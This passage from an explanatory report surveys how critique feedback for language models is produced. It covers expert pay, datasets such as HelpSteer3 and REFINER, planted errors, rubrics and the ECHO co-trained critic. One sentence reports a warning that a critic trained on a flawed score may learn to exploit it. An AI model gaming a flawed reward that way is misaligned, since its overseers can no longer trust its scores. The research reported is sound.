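| Mathematics | The final answer, or every step of a formal proof | Where an informal solution went wrong |
| Code | Whether it runs and passes tests | Faults the tests don't cover, and readability |
| Factual questions | Whether the answer matches a stored one or retrieved documents | Whether the documents are right |
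| Long reports | Whether documents support each claim | Emphasis, omissions and the quality of the argument |
| Advice | Factual claims and stated limits, such as a budget | Whether it suits the person |
| Creative writing | Length, format and required words | Whether it is any good |

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* gives a rough idea of how much work already has graded examples. The 29 public benchmarks it examined covered 924 of the 18,797 job tasks on a standard list, or about 5%. The true share is probably higher. The map leaves out private tests and those that models have largely solved, and Mercor profits from filling the gaps because it hires professionals to produce training data for AI companies.

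People also disagree about quality. In Scheurer and colleagues' 2023 ILF study, annotators chose the better of two short summaries. Two annotators agreed 70% of the time on a selected sample, compared with 50% expected by chance.

### What experts charge

Almost anyone can judge a summary of a Reddit post, but judging a legal brief requires a lawyer. Wang and colleagues similarly needed qualified people for the science and programming tasks in HelpSteer3.

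Such people are expensive to hire. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor's website listed an average rate of $86 an hour and total payments of about $2 million a day, enough for roughly 23,000 hours of work at that rate. The advertisements Fortune looked at ranged from $10 an hour for bilingual speakers to $150 for finance experts. By October, recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

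Advertised pay in this market varies widely by platform. For work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, the typical rate on 4 December 2026 was $300 an hour on the best-paying platform and $24 on the lowest-paying, according to *The AI Training Rate Card*, a daily count of advertised pay by the job board AITraining.jobs.

Good feedback also takes a long time to produce. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them"), a 2026 feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows a writer who joined a Mercor project in which several hundred people wrote sample requests, ideal answers and detailed lists of what made each answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. At Mercor's average rate, three hours of work would cost about $260 before the review.

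### Critiques that go out of date

A critique describes one draft by one model, so it is of little use for training a model that has learned to avoid the mistakes in that draft.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, looked for this change during reinforcement learning. They collected failed attempts by Qwen3-4B from early, middle and late in training, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a short diagnosis of each. In online shopping and web search, the late diagnoses differed clearly from the early ones. In household chores and simulated science experiments, the stages overlapped more because some errors persisted. The evidence is a set of plots made with a method that can exaggerate the separation between groups, but one would expect the general pattern from a model that is learning.

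Human datasets have the same problem over a longer period. The drafts in HelpSteer3 came from models such as Gemma 2 and Mixtral 8x7B, which are much weaker than current models. But the feedback doesn't become useless immediately. The HelpSteer3 critic seemed to help with drafts from a model stronger than most of those whose drafts it was trained on.

### What the datasets took to build

The collections in the next table differ in size and in where the feedback came from. Three of them use machine-generated feedback. *SelFee* (Ye, Jo and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT, the Volcano project used GPT-3.5, and *REFINER* (Paul, Ismayilzada and colleagues, 2023) used a program that plants errors. The sizes in the last four rows come from the survey by Kamoi and colleagues.

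| Dataset | Source of the feedback | Size |
|---|---|---|
| ILF, summaries | Hired annotators | 5,000 critiques for training |
| HelpSteer3, general requests | Over 7,000 annotators | 81,642 answers with feedback, 14,461 with edits |
| OpenAI's self-critiquing models, summaries | Paid labellers | 100,000 items |
| SelFee, general requests | ChatGPT | 178,000 items |
| Volcano, questions about images | GPT-3.5 | 274,000 items |
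| REFINER, mathematics, logic and moral choices | Planted errors | 20,000–30,000 items |

The rows don't all count the same thing. HelpSteer3 kept three annotators' comments on each answer, so its 81,642 answers carry about 245,000 critiques.

Only the ILF study allows an estimate of the cost per item. Collecting the data and evaluating the results cost $40,000, or $8 for each of the 5,000 training critiques. The $8 is an upper limit because the total also covers the later human evaluations and the annotators' other work on every post, which was to compare two summaries and write an ideal one. The cost is $6.25 per post if the 1,398 development and test posts are included.

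The ILF critiques were of very short texts, and each had to address only the most important fault. HelpSteer3's annotators reviewed answers that averaged more than 1,600 characters in the edited set, and their pay depended on their skills and where they lived, so the ILF figure is of little use for estimating what HelpSteer3's feedback cost to collect.

### Critiques from a stronger model

ChatGPT generated SelFee's training data by answering requests, then criticising and revising each answer until it found nothing more to change. Two LLaMA models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, then learned to write the whole sequence of draft, feedback and revision.

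GPT-4 scored the models' answers to 80 varied requests against ChatGPT's, which were set at 100. The smaller model scored 101.4 when it had to revise at least three times, and the larger one scored 98.2 when it could decide whether to revise. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a test this small is unreliable and that their models remained weak at mathematics, reasoning, facts and code. The scores also don't show how much the models learned from the critiques and how much from ChatGPT's answers.

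Even this substitute relied partly on stored answers. ChatGPT saw the correct answer when it wrote feedback for the collections of mathematics, code and mixed tasks, which total about 72,000 items.

A later result from the Korean university KAIST is stronger because people judged the summaries. Researchers there used only feedback from language models to train a small model, SummLlama3, to write summaries. Human judges preferred its summaries to those of Llama 3 70B, a model about ten times larger.

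Kamoi and colleagues point out that this approach is limited because the strongest model has no stronger model to learn from. Improving it this way would again take large-scale human annotation. A strong critic may also lack information about what the user needs. In the 2026 experiments by Yen and colleagues, critiques from a model that hadn't seen the task's requirements helped no more than starting again.

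### Errors planted in correct answers

REFINER introduces errors into correct answers. If the correct equation is 35 − 2, a program can change the minus sign to a plus and record that the operator is wrong. This produces a faulty draft and an accurate critique without anyone having to write them. A critic model with only 220 million parameters learns to write the critique from the problem and the equation.

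A second model learns to write equations and to correct them using such feedback. The table shows how many equations it got right on SVAMP, a set of short arithmetic word problems.

| Set-up | Correct equations |
|---|---|
| No critic | 34.1% |
| Feedback in training only | 39.8% |
| Feedback in training, trained critic in use | 47.2% |
| The same, with GPT-3.5 writing the critic's faulty examples | 44.1% |
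| Feedback in training, perfect critic in use | 66.0% |

The gap between the trained critic and the perfect one is partly due to the set-up. The model could revise three times with the perfect critic but only once with the trained one. The perfect critic also identified correct equations, which kept correct drafts from being changed, as an oracle label does.

The small critic also helped larger models. Its feedback raised ChatGPT's accuracy on SVAMP from 68.2% to 71.4%, while ChatGPT's own feedback didn't change it. However, when Paul and colleagues replaced a quarter of the perfect critic's comments with random ones, the equation writer did worse than with the trained critic. Replacing more than half clearly harmed its performance, because it had learned to rely on whatever the critic wrote.

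Planted errors work best when the list of possible mistakes is short. REFINER's critic failed on equations with several mistakes, and each type of task needed its own critic. CriticGPT also had a larger advantage on inserted bugs than on natural ones. It is hard to see how a program could plant the faults that matter most in a long report, such as a weak argument or the wrong emphasis.

### Scoring rubrics

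A rubric is a list of criteria that a good answer to a particular request should meet. Experts write it once, and a model can then use it to grade any number of drafts. It therefore stays useful longer than a critique, which applies to a single draft, but each new request needs a new rubric.

Huang and colleagues included rubrics among the baselines for their GOLF method, which trains models on chat and creative writing. The table shows average scores on tests of chat and creative writing.

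| Feedback in training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None, original model | 24.3 | 54.0 |
| A score from 1 to 10 | 35.8 | 63.0 |
| A score from 1 to 10, based on a rubric | 40.1 | 67.1 |
| A comparison with a good answer, plus critiques | 40.9 | 67.0 |

Rubrics added about four points to plain scoring and did about as well as critiques of individual answers. On the creative writing test, Llama scored higher with rubrics than with any other method, including GOLF. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote these rubrics and GPT-4o graded the results, so the experiment supports the rubric format but doesn't measure what an expert's rubric would add.

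Rubrics can also guide a revision directly, as in the checklist experiment by Lee and colleagues. Their main weakness is that they can omit important criteria. Models made little progress on checklist points that the feedback didn't mention, so a criterion the expert forgets to write down, or can't put into words, will probably have little effect on the revision.

### Critics that learn with the model

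If critiques go stale because the model changes, the critic can keep training as well. Li and colleagues call their version of this idea ECHO. The model attempts a task and receives a score between 0 and 1. The critic writes eight critiques of the attempt, and the model tries again with each one. Both then learn from the new scores. If the score rises from s₀ to s₁, the critic's reward is:

reward = ln((1 − s₀ + 0.1) / (1 − s₁ + 0.1))

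An improvement from 0.10 to 0.15 earns the critic a reward of about 0.05, while one from 0.90 to 0.95 earns about 0.29. The formula therefore encourages the critic to look for small faults in nearly perfect work. A critique that makes the result worse earns a negative reward.

The next table compares ECHO with GRPO, which uses scores without critiques, and with a version of ECHO whose critic doesn't learn. All results are for Qwen3-4B.

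| Task | GRPO, no critic | Frozen critic | ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 82.4 | 83.6 | 90.0 |
| Household chores | 87.5 | 85.8 | 91.3 |
| Science experiments | 79.1 | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| Web search | 33.3 | 40.3 | 47.3 |
| Average | 70.6 | 69.5 | 77.9 |

On average, a frozen critic was slightly worse than no critic, and the same was true for Qwen2.5-7B. But the frozen critic seems to have been the original model, without any training in writing critiques, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of staleness. A fairer test would train a critic to write critiques and then freeze it. The shopping results do fit the staleness explanation, since the frozen critic looked strong early in training and fell behind later.

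ECHO solves the problem of critiques becoming outdated, but it doesn't solve the problem of having no answer key. Each of its four tasks comes with a program that scores the outcome, for example by checking whether a purchase matched the request. Li and colleagues warn that if the score is flawed, the critic may learn to exploit the flaws.

A single model can also both give feedback and revise its solutions. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that trains a model on cases where its own feedback turned an incorrect solution into a correct one. The paper concludes that such methods need adjusting to each model's size and ability, which makes them harder to use.

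### How little human feedback is enough?

Kamoi and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had hardly explored training critics on small datasets, and recommended that researchers report the smallest dataset that works. Scheurer and colleagues' ILF study is a useful exception, although they trained a model to write better summaries, not critiques. They used 100, 1,000 and 5,000 critiques, and the results improved at each step, but 100 were too few to beat the model that had written the drafts. Because the results were still improving at 5,000, the study doesn't show how many critiques would be enough.

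Better feedback can partly make up for having less of it. In the group's 2022 study, 100 critiques had been enough for an improvement. The researchers had written these critiques themselves and often stated what the revision should include, whereas the hired annotators' comments varied more. In programming, where tests could filter out bad revisions, critiques of fewer than 200 programs gave a clear gain.

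In HelpSteer3's training records, the feedback model scored best after about three-quarters of its single pass through the data, so the last quarter brought no visible benefit. The edit model scored best at the end, which suggests that more human edits might have helped it. This evidence is weak because the best points were chosen using noisy scores from a short test, and stopping early isn't the same as training on a smaller dataset.

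Models can also extend a limited set of human data. *Aligning Large Language Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) started with a very small set of human choices between answers, then had the model produce new answers and label them itself. EnGRICH used 12,000 human critiques to build a grader for 48,000 further comparisons that had no human critiques.

### Do stronger models need less of it?

There is a good case that models can replace human critics. In 2024, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques of naturally occurring errors to human ones, and a prompted GPT-5 predicted people's choices between answers slightly better than a critic trained on human critiques. Paying a person to criticize a draft wastes money if a model can already identify the same problems.

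The opposing view is that human feedback matters most for errors a model can't detect. A critic model can score well on average by agreeing with people on most drafts, yet still miss the same errors as the model that wrote the drafts. Using planted errors, Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash was worse at judging revisions when it had needed feedback to fix the error itself.

The two views are compatible if people shift from criticising ordinary drafts to supplying what models lack, such as a user's unstated needs or a profession's standards. The informed critiques in the tests by Yen and colleagues were useful because the critic knew the requirements, which someone had to decide.

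Current spending supports this. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that Handshake's annualised revenue from AI training has risen from $550 million to nearly $1 billion. Handshake and its competitors contract with lawyers, doctors and people with doctorates to grade models' answers. The figure doesn't show how much this work improves the models, but AI companies are paying more for expert judgement even as their own models become better critics.
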